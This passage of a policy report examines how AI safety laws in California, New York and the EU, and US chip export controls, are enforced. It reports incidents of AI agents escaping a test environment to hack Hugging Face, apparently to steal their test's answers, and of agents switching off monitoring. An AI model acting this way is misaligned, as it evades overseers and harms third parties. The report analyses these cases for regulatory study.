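California and New York both considered much larger fines. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required yearly audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion in compute to train, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones.

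An earlier version of California's SB 53 set a flat cap of $10 million per violation. Legislators cut this to $1 million in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. In addition, they removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

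New York's fines fell in two steps. The first bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), capped fines at 5% of a developer's total spending on compute to train frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. It covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million, so the caps would have been above $5 million and $15 million. For a developer that had spent $2 billion, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. The bill also required yearly audits.

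The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature adopted set flat penalty caps of $10 million and $30 million and did not require audits. The New York State Senate text of this version still prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop a violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the amendments cut the caps to $1 million and $3 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

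The amended text omits both the ban on releasing dangerous models and the clause on court orders, although Gluck's comparison still lists court orders among the remedies. But it is stricter about false statements. The earlier version punished only those a developer made knowingly, while the amended act, like California's, also covers careless ones.

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that could face these fines, both states' cap for a first violation fell from 2% of revenue to 0.2%, and New York's cap for later violations fell from 6% to 0.6%. If Northlight has $10 billion in annual revenue, the lower caps of $1 million and $3 million are 0.01% and 0.03% of its revenue.

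By Becker's condition, neither a $10 million fine nor a $1 million fine would deter a single breach worth $50 million to the developer. The tenfold cut matters mostly when the gain is smaller, such as $5 million saved by skipping a round of tests. For large gains, the loss of two other provisions probably mattered more. These were the fines tied to compute spending, which would have grown with the size of the developer, and New York's ban on releasing dangerous models.

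### The EU's powers, from dialogue to recall

The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Unlike SB 53, the EU act therefore requires a company to address the dangers it finds. The act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed.

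Providers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not use its enforcement powers until a year later. The Commission says it prefers to start with conversations with providers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and plans to use its formal powers when these are not enough. This escalation resembles the pyramid Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

The European Commission's first formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, it can demand documents and answers, and must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's ordinary software interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

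Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also request that the provider reduce that risk.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so for a company at the American revenue threshold the cap is about 3% of revenue, or slightly more when the euro is worth more than the dollar. For Northlight, with revenue of $10 billion, the cap is $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

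In the text of Article 101 as of 27 July 2026, the same 3% cap applies to breaking the rules, ignoring an Article 91 request, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and denying access to a model. Some secondary accounts instead give a cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing to give information. That lower limit comes from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, lists the two limits separately.

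A company therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing the Commission access. The actual fine may still be smaller for a refusal, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach. The fine for withholding information applies only after a formal request, so a company that is evasive in a dialogue doesn't incur this fine until the Commission sends one.

Withdrawal could cost a company far more than a fine. If Northlight earns a fifth of its $10 billion in Europe, taking its model off the European market would cost it $2 billion a year. But the withdrawal power in Article 93 is worded as a request, and the penalty for ignoring a request under Article 101 is another fine of at most 3%. Northlight would lose less by paying $300 million once than by obeying, so the threat of withdrawal is credible only if the Commission can and will fine it repeatedly or stop sales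 in some other way.

A company has the right to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission fines it. It can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Who checks the compute figure

All these laws use training compute to decide which models need the closest attention, but none provides for routine outside checks of the figure. Model reports in California, New York and Illinois must include the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not how much compute the developer used. Each developer works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations.

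The state laws count computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its answers, as well as in the original training run. Northlight, which used 3 × 10^26 operations in total but declared only 8 × 10^25, therefore could not defend itself by saying that it had counted only the main run. But the attorney general would have to prove the true total before showing that Northlight owed the public any documents. Illinois's audit requirement would not help, because a developer that reports itself below the threshold has no duty to hire an auditor.

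New York's first bill would have gone further by requiring developers to report their updated compute cost to the attorney general every year. That figure would also have set the maximum fine, so a developer planning to break the rules would have had two reasons to understate it.

The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal came closest to a general reporting duty. It would have required quarterly reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. The proposal rested on an order by President Biden, which relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under that law, anyone who wilfully refuses to provide information for such reports can be imprisoned for up to a year or fined up to $10,000. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

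The EU still requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The provider must also record in its technical documentation how much compute it used, and the Commission can demand that documentation. A company that replies with a false figure risks the 3% fine, whereas in California it is unclear whether a false compute figure would count as a statement about catastrophic risk. However, the EU figure initially comes from the developer, and Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for inspectors to enter a data centre and count chips.

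Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26 operations, according to a statement by McCandlish that IT之家 reported. A model below that line is not a "frontier model" under any of the three state laws, so its developer doesn't have to publish a risk summary for it, apply the safety framework to it or report incidents involving it. This is true even if another model makes the company a large frontier developer. Anthropic may do all of this voluntarily, but a state could not fine it under these laws for stopping.

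New York's earlier bills partly addressed this problem by also covering models that a developer had made by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The version that the legislature adopted covered these models if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such clause. The EU's rules can cover more models because their threshold is a tenth as high and the Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

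By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions of covered developers and models. Under SB 53, it must consider whether people outside the company can verify that a developer or model is covered. Outsiders can largely verify revenue, since accountants already audit it at listed companies, but they can verify training compute only if someone outside the company keeps a record of it. The department can only make recommendations, so lowering or replacing the threshold would take a new law.

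## What happened when these laws were first tested in 2026?

California has sued OpenAI, apparently under older laws rather than SB 53, after the company's test agents hacked another company. A watchdog group has separately accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, over public documents. The European Commission has sent AI companies its first requests for information and may open formal investigations.

### Two sets of allegations under SB 53

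In early February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, alleged that the release violated the act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks models by risk, and this was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards to stop any such model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

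OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when a model with high cyber risk can also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but the company said it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

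SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so the dispute is over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the Midas Project's findings and points out that no independent body can settle such a question before a model goes on sale. A court could settle it afterwards if the attorney general sued. His office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

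Google's case was similar. On 12 February it updated a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation whenever an update materially improves performance. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluation applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests. Google published a document for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a week later.

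Anthropic, by contrast, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the act came into force. Gallagher calls it much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding measures. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where the state cannot enforce them. Fines for broken promises encourage this separation, but they were not the only pressure on Anthropic. In February it also loosened the voluntary policy by dropping its commitment to pause development, and its chief scientist blamed competition.

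In May, OpenAI also published a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company says explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI promises in it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber attack, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to give the model a tier from one to three for each risk.

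In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not done so for any of its three major releases since May: the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under that framework, which is the older one, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI's answer does not address that part of the accusation.

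This alleged breach was easy to detect because the promise and the model reports are both public. OpenAI published no tiers, but outsiders can't tell whether it assigned any internally. If a court found one violation for each release, the fines would total at most $3 million.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well two of its most capable models could hack. It ran them as agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in an environment that was supposed to be offline, without the filters that stop its public models from attempting dangerous attacks. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to their own test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 hostile actions, according to a letter to OpenAI from a group of state officials led by the Iowa Attorney General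 (2026).

OpenAI did not notice its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. It established that they were responsible only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July and said that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

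The attack may have broken SB 53 in two ways. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the models seemed to meet OpenAI's own definition of a "critical" cyber risk, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Continuing to develop models at that level without further safeguards would breach OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI gave Astra that rating in September, but this doesn't show that the models it tested in July had already reached that level.

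OpenAI may also have breached SB 53's rules on incident reports. Under the act, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported either here. The attack might still be reportable under the rule on models that deceive their developer, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. Reports go to the state's emergency office and are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI reported the attack.

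More incidents became public over the following months. OpenAI and other companies often disclosed them weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

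### Letters and a subpoena

Fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of evidence and warned that a court could penalise it if it did not. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop testing its models' ability to carry out complex attacks until it could show that it could run the tests safely.

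None of the 15 states has a law like SB 53. Their letter relied on general consumer protection and data privacy statutes, and no court order backed their request to stop the tests. Later that month, OpenAI asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in early September. At the end of the month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

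A company that withholds answers to an investigative subpoena faces little penalty at first. The attorney general has to ask a judge to order compliance, and the company is in contempt of court only if it defies that order. California's general contempt statute caps the fine at $1,000, although a judge can also jail a person who is able to obey the order but refuses. Bonta could instead file a lawsuit, which would let the state question witnesses under oath and ask the judge to punish a party that conceals documents.

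### The lawsuit of 16 November

Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its main company about seven weeks after the subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it tested them.

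| | What the state alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the attack | The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight | The incident was unprecedented, and it has since strengthened its safeguards |
| Discovery | OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
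| Other incidents | OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | Every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem |
| Answers to the state | OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to |

According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had counted 80 losses of control during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The admission supports the claim that the problem is widespread, but not the claim that each case harmed someone.

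The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas incompletely, with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to two reports the company had published, its own technical report and a separate independent report it had commissioned, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The two accounts could both be true, because a company can publish a good deal about one well-known attack and still refuse to hand over records of the others.

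Pusateri also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI. Four nonprofits had filed a broader suit on 12 November that also named Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite incidents involving models from more than one company, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

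### Why the state used older laws

The state's complaint does not appear to seek SB 53's own penalties. Its title page cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code allows public officials to act against a public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers a whole community. International Business Times UK lists only two claims, one under each of these laws. The state might still use SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of almost any other statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

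The omission is striking because the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies, which seems to be the kind of failure SB 53 was made for. But SB 53 covers such a failure only if the policy is part of the company's published framework. To win under SB 53, the state would also have to resolve disputes over ambiguous wording, like the February dispute.

The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for a fine, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to test its models safely and give up any profits from the conduct. SB 53 couldn't easily support such an order, because it sets no standard for safe testing. A nuisance claim lets the state argue that the testing itself endangered the public.

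The fines could be smaller or much larger than under SB 53, depending on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each of the two OpenAI defendants would pay at most $200,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers who read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

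In the first serious incident after SB 53 took effect, Bonta sued under laws that apply to any business rather than SB 53. His choice does not prove that SB 53 is too weak to use, because prosecutors often prefer laws that courts have already interpreted, and he may add claims once he has more evidence. The private plaintiffs could not seek SB 53's penalties, because only the attorney general can sue for them.

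According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's 2025 change of corporate structure, under a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model. That agreement gives him another way to put pressure on the company. Because OpenAI needed his approval, he could demand promises that SB 53 does not require.

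Lawsuits under the old laws can be slow. Californian cities and counties sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance in a case that began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. In the OpenAI case, no court had ruled on any of the allegations when International Business Times UK reported the filing. An early order restricting OpenAI's tests would matter far more than a fine many years later.

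### Requests from Brussels

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first requests for information in late August. It has asked more than 30 companies about the summaries of training data that the act requires them to publish. Outsiders can easily spot a missing summary, as with the missing risk tiers in California. The office later put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

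Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that sets deadlines for the incident reports the act requires. The first report of a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days of the company learning that a model was involved. Either the companies missed a deadline, or they thought the duty to report did not cover these incidents.

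They may have had grounds to think so, because it is disputed whether the act covers internal testing. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If that exclusion applies, an attack by an unreleased model during a test falls outside the rules. But the act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase was written for planned trials and doesn't fit an accidental escape onto the internet well.

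The act may apply differently to the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack. The Iowa attorney general's letter distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol from the other model in the test, which was unreleased. If Sol was already on the European market, the Commission can argue that its provider had every duty the act imposes. That argument is harder to make for the unreleased model, and the most dangerous models will often be ones a company has not yet released.

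Press reports in early December said the Commission might open formal investigations. Any fine would still take some time. The 3% fine can make the Commission's requests a heavier threat than a Californian subpoena, but only when the Commission makes them formally under Article 91.

### Who found the breaches, and who acted on them

OpenAI caused the Hugging Face attack but did not find it, and neither did inspectors. A larger fine for late reporting would not have helped, because OpenAI could not report an attack it had not noticed. Penalties that start when a company discovers an incident may favour companies that monitor their models badly. A duty to monitor test agents, backed by a penalty, would address this more directly. Until then, regulators rely on victims, independent researchers and the companies' own later reviews to find incidents.

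Finding out about an incident has also been easier than getting evidence of what happened. California knows that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but says it does not know what happened in most of those cases. The state therefore cannot tell which of them involved a violation of the law, or whether OpenAI's published reports are a fair sample of them.

California sued OpenAI even though the state benefits financially from AI companies. These companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta filed the suit within four months of the announcement of the attack. Republican attorneys general had threatened action before him, so a developer cannot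 count on either party to protect it.

That willingness followed a spectacular attack with an identifiable victim. The Midas Project's allegations about missing safeguards and risk tiers concerned duties meant to prevent such attacks, and California has not said that it is acting on them. A developer watching these cases could reasonably conclude that harming another company is risky, but it has learned much less about the consequences of ignoring its own framework.

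It is too early to tell whether the threat of punishment has changed OpenAI's conduct. On 16 September the company published new rules for disclosing incidents, promising to lean towards openness when unsure how much an incident matters. By then it had received the letter from the 15 states and Bonta had announced his investigation, but it had also faced two months of heavy criticism from the press and the public. Either the legal pressure or the criticism could explain the new rules. A better test will be whether OpenAI hands over the records of the remaining incidents, and whether it does so before a judge orders it to.

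## What backs the monitoring of chips and computing power?

A regulator that cannot get records from a developer may have more success with the companies that sell or rent chips to that developer. The United States already works through those companies to keep advanced AI chips away from China. Its export controls are the closest existing example of compute rules with heavy penalties, since a seller can be fined twice the value of an illegal sale and its managers can go to prison for 20 years. The controls govern who may have chips but do not cover the accuracy of developers' reports.

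### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls on advanced AI chips. Before November 2026, exporters generally needed a licence to send these chips to China, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, notably in Southeast Asia.

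A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Exporters now also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent and files reports. Wherever the data centre is, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the centre will give companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for Northlight's chips, such a cluster would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and about ten years for 10^26. The rule therefore stops a Chinese company from renting enough chips at one site to train a leading model, but does not restrict small rentals.

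A seller must collect the data centre's own checks on who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, so the seller cannot ship the chips unless it first resolves the doubt. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

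### Finding breaches and pricing them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns of breaches partly by visiting buyers. It made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after delivery, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The total includes checks on all types of controlled products, from aircraft parts to toxins. Investigators also demand sales records from manufacturers and interview customers.

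Informants could become another source of information about chip smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines their information leads to. The House still had to vote on it. A $250 million fine would bring a whistleblower $25 million to $75 million, enough to tempt someone inside a smuggling network.

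The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Penalties*. Criminal penalties reach 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. BIS can also bar a violator from taking part in American exports.

A fine of twice the sale's value grows with the offence, unlike the flat caps in the American disclosure laws. By Becker's condition, a server maker that earns a 10% profit on an illegal sale is deterred if the chance of paying the full fine exceeds 5%. For a smuggler who earns 50%, the chance must exceed 25%. But smugglers often work through shell companies with few assets, so prison is the threat that matters for them, and only those whom American police or their partners can arrest face it.

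### The record

BIS counts about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million for 2024. Most of the rise in civil penalties came from Cadence, a maker of chip design software, which agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million for exports to blacklisted Chinese organisations. Without that payment, civil penalties would have been about $13 million, close to the $10 million of the year before. The convictions in the annual report also include people who sent guns and drones to Mexico, so the totals are a poor measure of AI chip enforcement.

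The table compares the Cadence settlement with four other large cases. BIS's report covers the first, second and fourth. The others come from Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* and Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

| Case | Goods | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Chip design software and hardware | $95 million civil penalty, July 2025 |
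| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment | $252 million civil penalty, February 2026 |
| A network based around a Houston company | At least $160 million of Nvidia chips | One guilty plea and two men detained, December 2025 |
| Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder | $2.5 billion of servers | Charged in March 2026 |
| A man in California | Over $300 million of Nvidia chips | Arrested in 2026 |

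Punishment was slow even when the seller was a well-known American company. Applied Materials committed 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022, according to charging documents summarised in Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. It paid the penalty three and a half years after the last violation. BIS imposed the legal maximum, which implies that the equipment was worth about $126 million.

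Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At $25,000 a chip, the median would be worth $3.5 billion. The nonprofit C4ADS traced only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

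The three smuggling prosecutions in the table involve about $3 billion of hardware. If smuggling had continued at the median estimated rate for three years, these cases would cover a little under a third of the smuggled hardware by value. The Super Micro case alone accounts for five-sixths of that share. The actual chance of punishment is probably lower than a third, which would be a respectable rate. Most of the defendants have not been convicted, the estimate of smuggling could be several times too low, and a small network is harder to find than one that moves billions of dollars of hardware.

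BIS has few people for the work. It had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia when Grunewald and Fist wrote. Its enforcement arm had a budget of $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and the arm's head, David Peters, told Congress that current penalties did not deter violations, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. The president proposed to raise that budget by 123%, to about $194 million. BIS says it has since greatly expanded its enforcement staff. The maximum fine is already twice the value of the sale, so more inspectors would probably deter more violations than a higher maximum would, particularly among smugglers who could not pay the present one.

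Policy changes have also made the threat of punishment less clear. The Justice Department announced the Houston case on the same day that President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, one of the models in the case, to selected Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. A legal route reduces the profit from smuggling, much as the permit market in Gujarat gave polluting plants a lawful alternative. It also gives companies reason to hope that sales banned now will soon be allowed.

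### Megaspeed

The longest-running case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and was a major Nvidia customer. C4ADS links it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, more than fifty times the annual budget of BIS's enforcement arm. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. The company denies this, and nobody had announced charges against it by late November 2026.

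Detection did not hold up the Megaspeed case. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up suspicious activity, according to a government statement reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for sales records. In June its agents inspected Megaspeed with the Singapore police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

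Even so, a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight more months, the New York Times reported. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. The newspaper also reported that Commerce agents pursued the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

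BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. The inspection had taken place 17 months earlier, but less than four weeks had passed since the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China calls the spying accusation groundless. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS had blacklisted nobody since October 2025. Blacklisting needs no trial, so the evidence from June 2025 might have supported it much earlier. Similar companies would have to guess whether BIS acted because of the evidence or the news coverage.

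The listing may also have a loophole. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that it lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS replies that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever the chip was made.

### Taking away computing power

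Blacklisting a company cuts off its supply, which can cost it far more than a fine. But it affects only future purchases, and Megaspeed keeps whatever chips it already has.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to chips already in use by suspending its account. If Northlight earns all of its $10 billion a year from services that run on rented chips, a one-week suspension would cost it about $190 million in revenue, 190 times California's maximum fine for a first violation. None of the four disclosure laws discussed earlier gives a regulator the power to suspend this access.

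A provider has to know who its customers are to suspend the right account. Customer-identification rules, modelled on those for banks, would require providers to check each customer's owners and stated purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal in which providers count the chip-hours each customer uses and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. A customer could avoid the warnings by dividing its work among providers, unless they share their counts. The November rule requires ownership checks only to keep out companies from embargoed countries, and it does not cover data centres in the United States.

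Providers also have reasons not to look closely. A large developer may be a provider's biggest customer, and some providers own stakes in developers. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Providers therefore have a conflict of interest like that of the Gujarat auditors whose clients paid them. The export rules partly correct for this by making sellers liable for ignoring warning signs.

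### A chip that needs a renewed licence

Engineers have proposed building the sanction into the chip itself, so that the chip would stop working unless an authority kept renewing its permission. Ansari describes a detailed design for this by the researcher James Petrie.

1. The manufacturer builds thousands of small security circuits into the chip. Each controls a piece of logic that the chip cannot work without, and each permanently stores the licensing authority's public key, a number used to check signatures.
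2. A circuit generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the authority with a request for more computing.
3. If the authority is satisfied with the owner's conduct, it signs a licence for a certain amount of use with a private key that nobody else has.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds the amount to its allowance. Because the licence answers one particular random number, the owner cannot use it twice.
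5. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks its piece of logic and the chip becomes useless until a new licence arrives.

Ten thousand such circuits would take up about half a percent of the transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects that Petrie's estimate is too low, because protecting each circuit against physical tampering would require more transistors. The research organisation RAND describes a milder version, in which a chip without a licence drops to 1% of its normal speed. At that speed, Northlight's 87-day training run would take almost 24 years.

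With these designs, the authority punishes an owner by taking no action, so it doesn't need to collect a fine. It still has to detect violations, and for that it relies on the same reports and inspections as any other regulator.

Whoever holds the private key can switch off every chip that needs a licence. The holder could be the manufacturer, the US government or a group of governments. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most members of such a group. If all five governments in a group must sign each licence, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing, but if three signatures are enough, three governments would have to refuse together.

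Nvidia says no one can remotely disable its chips today. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the company's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, reports where a chip is but cannot disable it.

### What works now and what is still research

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level because they come in simpler and more secure versions. The table gives examples.

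| Readiness | Learning how chips are used | Checking claims | Forcing compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power use, customs data | On-site inspections | Export controls, suspension of cloud accounts |
| Needs engineering | Customer identification, location checks by software, chip registers | Signed reports from existing security features | External limits on the size of clusters |
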